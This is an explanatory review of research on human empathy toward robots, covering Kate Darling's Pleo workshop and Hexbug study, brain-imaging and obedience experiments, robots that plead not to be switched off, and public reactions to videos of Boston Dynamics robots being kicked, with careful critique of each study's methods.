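# Empathy toward robots: Kate Darling's work and the evidence from social robotics

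## Kate Darling, the robot dinosaur workshop and The New Breed

Many people hesitate to hurt a robot, or dislike watching someone else do it, even when they know that the machine cannot feel anything. Kate Darling, who came to robots from law and economics, is the researcher who did most to bring this reaction to public notice. She spent 14 years at MIT. Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates* (2026) reported in March that she is now research lead for robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute. The institute appears on an earlier version of her website as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, named after the company that makes the robot dog Spot.

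Her interest goes back to 2008, when she bought a Pleo, a toy robot baby camarasaurus with a camera in its snout and sensors for touch and sound. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, Darling (2021) describes urging a friend to pick the toy up by its tail because she knew a tilt sensor would make it react and wanted him to see it. The dinosaur squirmed, shook its head and began to whimper. As the cries grew louder, her curiosity turned into near panic, and she told him he could put it down. Then they both petted it. She was embarrassed to be trying to make the toy feel better when she had known exactly how it would react.

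Anthropomorphism means attributing human or animal qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that may lack them. Empathy means sharing what another seems to feel, or responding to it emotionally. It does not require believing that the other really feels it, so Darling could empathise with a Pleo while knowing it was a robot. People can anthropomorphise a Pleo or empathise with it whether or not it has moral status, which means mattering morally for its own sake and so being something that others can wrong.

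If a robot had moral status, its own interests would give people a direct reason to treat it well. An indirect reason rests on how an act affects people, or on what it shows about the person doing it. There is an indirect reason not to torment a Pleo in front of a child who loves it, even if no robot has ever felt anything. Darling's early case for protecting robots was also indirect. In a paper on legal rights for social robots, which Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes, she reasoned that if society protects animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' capacities, it may well want to protect social robots for the same reason.

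### Why people respond to machines socially

People need very few cues to see a mind at work. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. The shapes had no faces and made no sound, but nearly all the viewers described the film as a story about characters.

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass extended the idea to computers, television and other media. Their hypothesis, the media equation, is that people treat such media socially, much as they treat one another. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, an experimental paper that builds on this hypothesis, describes how a few cues, such as interactivity, the use of language or a role that a person would normally fill, automatically trigger social habits. People focus on those cues instead of the fact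 that a computer has no feelings. Reeves and Nass attributed the habit to a long period of history when only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain never had to learn to tell it from an imitation.

The hypothesis probably no longer holds for every machine. The theory that grew out of the original study is called CASA, for "computers are social actors". Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated that study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. The effect may occur only with technology that is still new. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a related proposal, that people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them. If so, how people treat a Pleo they met an hour ago is a poor guide to how people treat one they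 have owned for years.

A Pleo offers more to respond to than a desktop computer. In a November 2013 talk, summarised in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013), Darling named three things that make people bond with robots: they are physical objects rather than images on a screen, they seem to act on their own, and their makers often give them expressions that people associate with feelings. Caleb Chung, who designed the Pleo and had earlier helped create the Furby, an owl-like talking toy, worked from a similar list. He told the radio programme Radiolab (2011) that a toy feels alive if it shows emotions, registers what goes on around it and changes over time. Darling's Pleo did all of this in the few seconds it hung by its tail.

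The same programme ran an informal test with a Furby. Freedom Baird, a former graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that her own Furby said "Me scared" whenever she held it upside down, and that this made her hurry to turn it back. At her suggestion, the hosts asked six children, about seven years old, to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down, each for as long as they felt comfortable. The children held the hamster for eight seconds on average and the Furby for about a minute. They held the doll for about five minutes and stopped because their arms were tired.

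One of the hosts concluded that the children had treated the Furby more like the hamster than like the doll. This is true of the differences in seconds but less clear in proportion, because they held the Furby more than seven times as long as the hamster, and it is unknown how long they would have held the doll if their arms had been stronger. The test also involved only six children, who all followed the same order and could hear one another's reactions. Their comments afterwards are perhaps more useful than the times. One girl felt guilty and did not want the Furby to be scared, though she also said that it was "a toy and all that, but still". When the host asked whether the Furby felt fear as she did, she answered yes, then no, then that she was not sure.

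### The Lift workshop

Seven-year-olds might be unsure what a Furby is, but adults have less reason to be. In February 2013, Darling tried something harsher on a group of adults in a workshop at Lift, a conference in Geneva. She ran it with Hannes Gassert, one of the conference's main organisers, whom she knew from school. Darling gives the fullest account of the workshop.

About 30 people came, most of them between 25 and 40. Darling and Gassert divided them into five groups and gave each group a Pleo to play with. The groups petted the robots, tried to feed them plastic leaves and named them when asked. The organisers then handed out pipe cleaners and construction paper for a fashion contest, which all five dinosaurs won. After about 45 minutes, they announced a coffee break and told the groups to tie up their robots to keep them from escaping. Some people protested, but the groups leashed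 the Pleos to the table legs and left the room.

When the participants returned, the organisers told them that the robots had tried to run away and had to be punished. A few people gently scolded their Pleo, but the organisers said the punishment had to be physical. Some participants then tapped their robot softly on the back. One woman held her group's Pleo in her arms so that nobody could strike it, and another participant removed the batteries, explaining a little sheepishly that this would spare it the pain. Darling and Gassert assured everyone that damage to the toys did not matter, but this did not change how the participants behaved.

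The organisers then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had planned to see who would hit a robot and who would not, and how that split shifted as the violence increased, but everyone refused. So they improvised, offering to spare any group's Pleo if one of its members hit another group's with the hammer. One woman agreed, stopped mid-swing, bent down to pet the dinosaur, tried again and gave up. Finally the organisers threatened to destroy all five robots unless somebody struck one with the hatchet. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo and struck it on the neck several times until it stopped moving, while some of the others covered their eyes. The room went quiet, and Gassert suggested a moment of silence as a dark joke.

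In the discussion that followed, everyone agreed that the Pleo was an unfeeling machine. They said mistreating it made them uncomfortable, but when Darling and Gassert asked whether the law should protect robots from abuse, most called the idea ridiculous. Darling later looked at photographs of the moment of destruction and thought the participants' faces did not match their talk of an unfeeling machine.

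Accounts of the workshop differ in small ways. Zuckerman's notes mention six robots and an audience of legal scholars, while the book mentions five robots and conference participants. Fisher's 2013 article *Is It OK to Torture or Murder a Robot?*, which also gives the month of the workshop, matches the book on the refusals, the final threat and the silence.

Darling writes that the workshop "wasn't science". It had no control group. Nobody received a stuffed dinosaur, a Pleo that was switched off, or a Pleo without a name and a paper hat, so we can't tell whether the participants were protecting a lifelike robot, a toy they had just spent most of an hour with, or a team mascot. At the November talk, Andy Sellars, a lawyer at the Digital Media Law Project, said the exercise could be repeated with stuffed animals and asked whether anyone would worry about people who tortured those. Darling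 answered that the MIT researcher Sherry Turkle had found evidence that children do distinguish robots from stuffed animals. Turkle said on Radiolab that a child projects a story onto a doll but engages with a robot as if it had a story of its own. This is a reason to expect that people would treat a Pleo differently from a stuffed dinosaur, but the Geneva workshop didn't test that.

The number of refusals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the thirty participants did not decide independently. They watched one another, giggled together and heard the first objections together, and the woman with the hammer had onlookers around her and two organisers urging her on. This pressure may have held back someone who privately thought the robot was only a toy, and it eventually led someone to destroy one. The last choice was peculiar in any case, since a person who cared about the Pleos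 had good reason to destroy one to save four. Darling considers another explanation, that people were reluctant to break expensive equipment, but doubts it.

The participants may also have known what to expect, although the book calls them unsuspecting. The organisers' description, which IEET's *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014) reproduces, announces a workshop on the psychology of "hurting and killing robots". Anyone who had read it in advance would have known roughly what the workshop involved, and may have played along.

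Still, the workshop showed that a roomful of adults can refuse to strike a machine even though they all agree it feels nothing. It could not show how common this reluctance is or whether it has much to do with empathy. Those questions led Darling to a more controlled study in which people hit small toy robots called Hexbugs.

### Animals as the comparison

The discussion in Geneva reminded Darling of the early animal rights movement in the West, when people readily agreed that cruelty to animals felt wrong but balked at making laws against it. In *The New Breed* (2021), she builds on this likeness to argue that animals are a better comparison for robots than humans are. In an interview for Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she argued that people compare robots to themselves without noticing it, which leads to stories in which the machines rise up or replace everyone.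 Animals sense, learn and act on their own, as robots do in their way, and people put them to work because their abilities were different from human ones. An ox, for example, pulls a plough better than a farmer does, and people don't judge it by human standards.

In the book, Darling likens proposals to hold a robot or an algorithm accountable for harm that nobody foresaw to medieval animal trials, which now look absurd. For much of the Middle Ages, European courts tried animals for crimes, with defence lawyers and under the rules that applied to people. A pig could be tried for injuring a child. Far older laws, written on clay tablets, treated a goring by an ox that had wandered into the street as a matter of human responsibility. Darling still takes this approach to robots. At a talk in Barcelona that Nextgov covered in 2026, she said that people and organisations should answer for failures,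 "and not the machines themselves".

Her other example, pet dogs, bears more closely on empathy. Keeping a dog purely as a member of the family is a fairly recent habit in Western society, and some psychologists at first feared that it would weaken people's ability to form friendships with each other. Darling says the fear proved groundless, and she wonders whether robots might also add to people's existing relationships without displacing any. The history of dogs can only suggest this, and Darling herself points to a difference that makes it less reassuring. She told WIRED that a robot can pass on its owner's secrets, and that the company behind it may charge to keep it "alive".

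In *Do we love robots more than animals?* (2022), an essay for the RSPCA, the British animal welfare charity, Darling argues that people have protected animals based more on attachment than on any consistent view about suffering. Some communities eat cows but are appalled at eating horses, and campaigns to save the whales took hold once people found out that whales sing. If she is right, laws about robots may one day also depend on people's attachment to them, whatever philosophers conclude about whether machines can feel.

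In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018) had already objected to this analogy. They grant that robots and animals are both unlike us, that both can be useful, and that people become attached to both. But they find the analogy misleading about moral status, legal liability and whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other. They argue mainly that animals have moral status because they are sentient and can suffer, whereas robots "suffer" only metaphorically. They also worry that the analogy tends to blur the line between humans and machines.

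Darling agrees with these critics that robots do not suffer. The RSPCA essay says that robots suffer "no differently from a kitchen blender" and that people should not treat robots and animals the same. Her comparison is mainly about how people behave when something moves and whimpers, which the objection does not address. She also does not want people to feel for robots in every setting. When Lalji asked her about military robots in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), she favoured training soldiers not to personify bomb-disposal robots, because some soldiers had reportedly risked their lives to save the machines.

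The philosopher John Danaher has a bolder reply. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he disputes that anyone can rule out robot suffering in advance. He argues that claims about moral status need evidence that others can check. Because sentience is private, the best evidence of it is behaviour, in animals as in people. A robot that behaved as a sentient animal does, with nothing in its behaviour to suggest otherwise, should therefore count as having moral status. Danaher does not say that present robots meet this standard. On his view, behaviour outweighs every other kind of evidence, including knowledge of the program. Many readers will disagree with him about cases like the Pleo. Darling saw its distress but also knew that a tilt sensor had set it off, and most people would give more weight to what she knew about the sensor.

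The two sides differ less on liability than they seem to. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that manufacturers or owners should pay for the harm robots do. They think the law can require this by treating robots as somewhat unpredictable manufactured products, without comparing them to horses and dogs. They note that people design a robot's circuits and write its code, whereas an animal trainer works with a creature that nobody made. Danaher answers that no one fully understands a machine that teams assemble from existing parts and opaque software. He adds that the animal analogy helps rebut the claim that a robot's autonomy excuses its maker, since the law already holds people liable for animals with minds of their own. Darling uses the goring ox in roughly the same modest way.

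The hardest point to answer concerns Darling's argument that violence toward lifelike robots might encourage violence elsewhere. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that, even if it did, society could restrict how companies design robots rather than how people treat them, for instance by forbidding displays of pain. No such option exists for animals. Danaher accepts that design could help but doubts that it would go far enough, because people tend to anthropomorphise anything that appears to act on its own, and a robot that did not appear to do so would hardly be a robot. A manufacturer could easily make a Pleo that doesn't whimper, but it would still have to move, and Heider and Simmel's viewers anthropomorphised shapes on the basis of movement alone.

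## Laboratory experiments on harming robots

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) told 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that scuttles like an insect, and timed how long they hesitated. The researchers expected longer hesitation if the robot moved, if it came with a story, or if the participant was compassionate by temperament. Movement alone made little difference to how long people hesitated.

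### The Hexbug study

The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and knew that the study involved robots, but not that they would have to strike one. Each first watched a Hexbug that either ran around a small enclosure or lay still. Some then read that the robot's name was Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about an "object" that had moved around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then placed the robot on a magnet that held it still, gave the participant a mallet and told them to strike it. The three story conditions and two movement conditions made six groups of 16 to 18 people.

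The researchers measured hesitation as the time between the end of the instruction and the blow. They recorded each refusal as one second longer than the longest time they had measured. On average, people hesitated for 5.44 seconds after reading about Frank, 6.06 seconds after reading about the object's experiences and 3.53 seconds with no story. They hesitated about as long before hitting moving robots (4.84 seconds) as motionless ones (5.13 seconds).

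The stories' effect is less certain than it looks from these averages. Darling and her co-authors used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and their p-values were just under the usual limit of 0.05. Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled the p-values, and neither story's effect would have been significant. The researchers found a stronger result when they combined the two stories and looked only at motionless robots. People waited 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without. This difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data. The difference was much smaller for moving robots, 5.05 seconds against 4.44, and not significant. Darling and her colleagues suggest that some participants may have disliked anything that scurried, or that the stories may have raised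 expectations that the toy's simple movements didn't meet, but they tested neither explanation.

Waiting times did not differ significantly between the two stories, and people waited slightly longer before striking the nameless object, so the study also does not show that naming a robot makes people more reluctant to harm it. Participants without a story had no other text to read, so the extra seconds in the story groups might come from learning anything about the robot, including that the lab had kept it for months.

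The clearest result was that participants with more empathic concern, a general tendency to feel compassion for others, waited longer. Those in the upper half on this scale waited 6.39 seconds and the rest 3.55, a difference that also remained significant after correction. The scale was one of three that participants filled in after the experiment, all from a standard empathy questionnaire. The other two, fantasy (how readily people identify with fictional characters) and personal distress (the discomfort they feel when bad things happen to others), had no significant effect.

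This is better evidence of empathy than the effect of the stories, since a person who worries only about breaking an expensive toy has no obvious reason to score high on compassion. It isn't conclusive, because compassionate people may also be more careful with other people's property. Participants also answered the questionnaire just after being asked to smash something, and whether they hesitated could have affected how they described themselves. Darling and colleagues assume it did not, because the questionnaire measures a stable trait.

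They also report that stories had more effect on compassionate people. Empathic concern correlated with hesitation at 0.37 when a motionless robot had a story and at −0.12 when it had none. But this analysis left out everyone who had seen a moving robot, about half the sample, and the researchers chose the motionless robots because the effect of the stories was largest there. The difference was only just significant (p < 0.044), so it needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

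### Measuring the body and the brain

Other researchers have looked for more direct signs of feeling than a few seconds' delay. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people one video of someone treating a Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. They measured arousal through skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. The torture video produced more arousal, more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and viewers expressed concern for the robot. Some viewers had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference. A Pleo's mistreatment may therefore bother people even if they have not had time to grow attached to it, as the groups at the Lift workshop had. Researchers cannot tell pity from shock or disgust by skin conductance, however, so the evidence of empathy comes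 mainly from what the viewers said they felt.

The same group later used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to compare responses to a person, a robot dinosaur and an inanimate object. Their first report covered 14 people. Other researchers have emphasised different parts of the results. In *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, Chin, Haring and Kim (2023) note that human and robot videos produced similar activity in several regions, including the amygdala and the insula. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) write that violence against a human produced a stronger response than violence against a robot in the right limbic system, which is involved in emotion. Both can be true, since the same regions may respond to a person and a robot, but more strongly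 to the person.

Suzuki and his co-authors ran an experiment with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp from moment to moment. They showed 15 students photographs of human and robot hands, with a knife either cutting a finger or lying safely to one side. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the painful scenes produced a significantly larger signal than the harmless ones only for human hands. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, they did so for both kinds of hand. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. But finding a significant effect only for human hands does not prove that the two effects differ, and the researchers acknowledge that a direct comparison fell short of significance (p = 0.079). The robot hand was also shaped like a human one, so the later response might have been to the sight of a cut finger,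 whatever it was made of.

In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) used fNIRS, which estimates activity near the surface of the brain by shining infrared light through the scalp. The 39 student participants looked at human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing the skin or casing, and rated how much pain each was in. They rated pain higher for faces with needles than for those without, and higher for humans than for robots. However, their brain activity did not differ significantly between human and robot pain.

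The scans also showed no significant difference between faces with a needle and faces without one, even when the faces were human. Participants' ratings show that they noticed the needles, so the scans probably missed a response to them. The scans could just as easily have missed a difference between humans and robots, so they don't establish that the brain responds to a robot's pain as it does to a person's. Chin and colleagues calculated that they had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a smaller one. They also measured only the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

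A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but in a small sample it is usually compatible with a fairly large difference too. To show that people feel equal empathy for robots and humans, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter and test enough people to rule out anything larger. Neither Suzuki's group nor Chin's did this.

The questionnaire results are another reason for caution, because the scale that predicts people's reactions differs between studies. Darling and colleagues report that it was fantasy in the Pleo video study, while their own study pointed to empathic concern. Chin and colleagues found that people who scored high on personal distress showed more brain activity in one area when they saw a needle in a human or robot face. Suzuki's group found no link with any scale. Darling and colleagues suggest that a robot on a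 screen and a robot on the table may evoke different kinds of empathy. That is possible, but chance could produce the same pattern in samples of this size.

### When people go ahead

Sympathy for a robot does not always stop people from harming it. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urged people to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu replaced the victim with a robot that had a moving face and arms. Twenty students and employees of a Dutch university taught it pairs of words and raised the voltage by 15 volts after every mistake. The robot shook its arms, complained that the shocks hurt and refused to go on. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times.

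All 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent of Milgram's participants in the version that Bartneck and Hu copied. This suggests that people care less about a robot than about a person, but it's a poor measure of how much less. The human figures came from Milgram's experiments decades earlier, not from a comparison group at the same university. Everyone also reached the top of the scale, so the experiment could not measure how much further they would have gone. Bartneck and Hu write that the participants showed compassion for the robot while they shocked it, which the voltages alone don't reveal.

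In their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu asked 25 design students to kill a robot with a hammer. The robot was a cheap crawling toy that followed light, and each student guided it with a torch for three minutes. Some robots steered well, while others steered poorly because of a badly adjusted sensor. A computer then reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter told the student to kill it at once, before it could pass on its genes. All 25 robots ended up damaged, although one student protested that the robot was "innocent" and another called the task inhumane. Almost everyone on the few usable recordings giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's participants had.

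Students hit the robots that steered poorly about three times as often as those that steered well. Bartneck and Hu took this as a sign that a robot's intelligence affects how people treat it, but they admit that the number of blows is hard to interpret. One hard blow might be a mercy killing, and a series of light taps might be an attempt to do as little damage as possible. The two kinds of robot did not differ significantly in how badly they were broken. The researchers had also planned to measure how long the students hesitated, but a faulty camera failed to record sound for two thirds of them.

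These students in Eindhoven killed their robots, which everyone at the Lift workshop in Geneva had at first refused to do. Their crawling toys, unlike the robots in Geneva, did not whimper or have faces. The social pressure also differed, because an experimenter insisted to each student that the killing was absolutely necessary for the study, whereas people at the workshop watched their friends refuse.

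### Robots that object

Switching a robot off does no visible damage, so researchers can study more expensive machines this way. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with the iCat, a desktop robot with an expressive face. The instructions warned that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After eight minutes the experimenter told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

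All 38 people in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took 11.8 seconds on average if it had given bad advice in a pushy manner, and 34.5 seconds if it had given good advice politely. Only eight people played with the polite, clever robot, though, and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people saw this robot as more alive, but they never asked the players about this, and some may have waited just to let a pleasant partner finish speaking.

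In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Aike Horstmann and colleagues gave 85 people the choice of switching off Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao told about half of them that it was afraid of the dark and pleaded to stay on. According to Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot*, a repost of a Verge news story, 13 of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent.

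Horstmann's team also varied whether Nao was sociable or strictly functional beforehand. People liked the functional robot less, but they hesitated longest when it objected to being switched off. If hesitation measured only sympathy, they should have hesitated longest when the sociable robot objected. Surprise is a better explanation, because people need a moment to make sense of a robot that has talked only about its tasks and suddenly begs for mercy.

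Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) staged a similar protest in front of 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, Robovie, until an experimenter interrupted its turn in a game and put it in a closet despite its objections. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought that it deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically, but also that people could buy and sell it and that it had no right to vote or be paid. The 15-year-olds attributed less to Robovie than the younger children did. The children only watched the robot go into the closet, so the study shows how they judged its treatment, not whether they would have done the same. Unlike participants in most of the studies with adults, many of the children believed that the robot could feel. Their sympathy may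 have followed from that belief, whereas the adults in Geneva felt uneasy without believing this.

Marieke Wieringa's research with adults comes closest to isolating the effect of apparent pain. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes one of her experiments, in which people could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most readily shook a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. People also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed. This design has two advantages over timing a hammer blow. Participants had to do more of the boring task to spare the robot, and the silent robot was worth as much as the whimpering one, so its price cannot explain the difference. Some people may have stopped because the noise was unpleasant, but annoyance would not explain the guilt.

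People can feel guilty about harming a robot without believing that it feels pain. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, who read about a robot named George. His caretaker either stabbed his sensors with a scalpel or looked after him. George could either detect and show emotions or had no emotional abilities. Participants then rated how far they agreed that he could feel pain, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the larger experiment, harm raised the average rating from 2.14 to 2.73 for the emotional George and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the unemotional one. Harm therefore made people slightly less sure that a robot feels nothing, but on average they still disagreed that it could feel pain.

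However, among participants who gave George the same rating for pain, those who had read about the stabbing attributed less of a mind to him in other respects. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been justifying the harm to themselves. The stabbing changed participants' opinion of the caretaker far more than their opinion of George. They thought a man who stabbed a robot was much less likely to be kind and helpful in general.

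### Other reasons to hesitate

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they had hesitated to hit a robot. Their participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which chatted with them about food and pretended to play the saxophone. The experimenter later gave them safety goggles and a mallet and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head. Anyone who stood up to do it learned that they would not have to. In interviews with 65 of the participants, some spoke of Pepper as a social being. Others worried about the cost, did not believe the mallet was meant seriously, needed time to take in the instruction or felt pressure from the experimenter's authority.

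Participants mentioned cost even though the experimenter had told everyone that this Pepper was shatterproof and easy to repair. Cost is less likely to have worried people with the Hexbug, a toy so cheap that Darling's team gave one to every participant. Still, in both stories this particular Hexbug had been in the lab for months, which could have made it seem harder to replace.

Surprise is harder to rule out in the Hexbug study. The stories added two or three seconds of hesitation, about as long as someone might need to absorb a strange request. Darling and colleagues restarted the timing after answering any question that showed a participant had misunderstood, but they could not correct for people who were puzzled and said nothing. The instruction to smash the robot is also more puzzling to someone who has just read a story giving its name and favourite colour.

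Obedience can hide a person's empathy for a robot, and surprise can be mistaken for empathy. In Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck accepts that his hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than willingness to abuse robots. Someone who feels sorry for a robot but always does what experimenters ask will strike it quickly, and the short delay before the strike will look like indifference.

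People in a laboratory also know that someone is watching them. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that participants want to make a good impression, and that some may treat a robot rudely in order to seem rational. Others may hesitate in order to seem kind. An experimenter who introduces a friendly robot and then brings out a mallet gives participants a fairly strong clue to the study's purpose, and people who read about Frank got a stronger clue than people who read nothing.

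The link with empathic concern makes it unlikely that price and surprise explain all of the hesitation in the Hexbug study. But compassionate people may also be more eager to appear kind, or slower to break anything that belongs to someone else. An experiment could test this by asking them to smash an object that is worth as much as the robot but isn't lifelike, such as a cheap watch. If they hesitated just as long over the watch, their concern would have little to do with robots. None of the hammer and mallet experiments included such an object.

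## Videos of kicked robots and the treatment of robots in public

People who watch a video of someone kicking a robot have not been told by an experimenter to hit it with a mallet, so their reactions avoid some of the problems of the laboratory studies. The best-known example is a video that Boston Dynamics, then owned by Google, released in February 2015 to introduce Spot, a four-legged robot weighing 160 pounds (about 73 kilograms). In the video, Spot climbs stairs and crosses rough ground, and employees kick it in the side to show how well it keeps its balance.

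Many viewers objected. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quotes a Reddit user who knew that Spot was not sentient but expected to feel "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". The animal rights group PETA said that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate". A year later Boston Dynamics showed an employee using a hockey stick to push its humanoid robot Atlas and knock a box out of its grip. Many viewers considered this abusive too. According to Bartneck and Keijsers, the company has since added a disclaimer to its videos that such treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot".

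### What the comments can show

These protests are weak evidence of moral concern, partly because so many of them were jokes. The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack* described the response to Spot as "not-so-serious outrage". The technology writer Aliya Barnwell mentioned a site selling "Stop Robot Abuse" T-shirts with a picture of the kick, and told readers to expect "another round of sarcastic sympathy for robots" after the company's next video. Someone who bought the T-shirt may also have felt real discomfort at the video, but nobody can tell that from the joke alone.

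Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, used six computer models to label 103,413 YouTube comments as positive, negative or neutral. The comments were on videos of robot abuse, including videos of Spot and Atlas. All six models gave the same label to only 26.5 per cent of the comments. Most of these were labelled negative, and many of the negative comments expressed pity or called for the bullying to stop.

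The labels are hard to interpret outside that subset. Three of the models were general-purpose language models, which the researchers instructed to count remarks about robots taking revenge as negative, along with pity and anger at the abuse. A "negative" comment could therefore express sympathy for a robot or fear of one. Keeping only the comments on which all six models agreed removed the science-fiction references from the negative group, but probably also much of the sarcasm. People also found sarcasm hard to classify, and two human readers gave the same label to only about three quarters of a sample of 900 comments.

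Commenters are also a small, self-selected group of viewers. When Tolj and colleagues collected their data, the Atlas video had about 41 million views and 47,000 comments, or roughly one comment for every 865 views. Early comments can set the tone for later ones. The comments show that some viewers felt sorry for the robots, but not how many did or how strongly. To learn that, researchers have to question people who did not choose to comment.

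### Asking viewers directly

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, showed 160 people one video each. Four groups watched Spot or Atlas, either showing what it could do or trying to do something while a person interfered, for instance by hitting it with a hockey stick. A fifth group watched a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The viewers then rated the robot's mind, which psychologists who study mind perception usually divide into experience, the ability to feel, and agency, the ability to plan and act. They also rated its consciousness, its ability to feel pain and its moral patiency, meaning how much it deserved compassion and protection from harm.

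The researchers expected to find what psychologists call the harm-made mind. In earlier experiments, people attributed more of a mind to a corpse, a patient in a vegetative state or a robot if someone had deliberately abused it. The usual explanation is that people think of a wrong as involving someone who does it and someone who suffers it, so when they see a person acting cruelly, they imagine that the victim has a mind that can suffer. On this account, seeing the abuse leads people to perceive a mind, whereas one would normally expect people to object to abuse because they already think the victim can feel.

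Harm did not raise mind perception overall (p = 0.649), and viewers thought Spot was more conscious when nobody was interfering with it. That difference may have had little to do with harm, because the videos also differed in what the robots did. The unharmed Spot opened a door, and Küster and colleagues suggest that viewers were impressed by this unexpectedly human ability. A fairer test would show the same robot doing the same task with and without the hockey stick.

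The experiment might also have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 43 people in each of four groups, but some participants watched the Roomba, which left only about 32 in each. The harm may also not have looked cruel enough. If the effect depends on seeing malice, engineers visibly testing a machine might not produce it. In Wieringa's experiment, the caretaker with the scalpel had no such reason for the harm, and harm did slightly raise the ratings for pain.

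Harm did affect moral patiency, though only for Atlas. Viewers thought the harmed Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the unharmed one (p = 0.002) and more than the harmed Spot (p = 0.006). Yet they rated Atlas as less conscious than Spot overall, and hardly anyone thought either robot could feel pain (the average ratings were 1.50 for Atlas and 1.75 for Spot on a seven-point scale). People can apparently want to protect a robot without first deciding that it has a mind, as the participants in Geneva did.

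Viewers' disapproval was mild, however. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated the treatment of Atlas 3.13 and that of Spot 3.91, which is almost exactly neutral. The comments were much harsher than these ratings.

### Identical abuse of a person and a robot

The study did not compare robots with people, and it would be hard to film anyone treating a person the same way. Bartneck and Keijsers solved this problem with a spoof of the Boston Dynamics videos that the special-effects company Corridor Digital released in 2019. In the spoof, people kick, insult and eventually shoot at a computer-generated Atlas robot. An actor played the robot during filming, and the company shared both versions, so the researchers could show the same abuse with either a human or a robot victim.

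Each participant watched 14 clips of abuse with the same victim, either a human or a robot, followed by two clips in which the victim fought back. They rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". Among the 127 people in the analysis, abuse scored 2.40 on average when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot. Both averages lie between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not significant (p = 0.275). Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that the participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human.

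That conclusion is too strong. A difference of this size, with this much variation between participants, is compatible with anything from a slight preference for the robot to a gap of more than a third of a point in the human's favour. The researchers had excluded 39 of their 166 participants for having seen the video before or finding it unrealistic. Those 39 were less inclined to anthropomorphise animals and nature, so excluding them may have left a sample more sympathetic to robots. With everyone included, the averages were 2.41 for the human and 2.61 for the robot, and the difference was closer to significance (p = 0.076).

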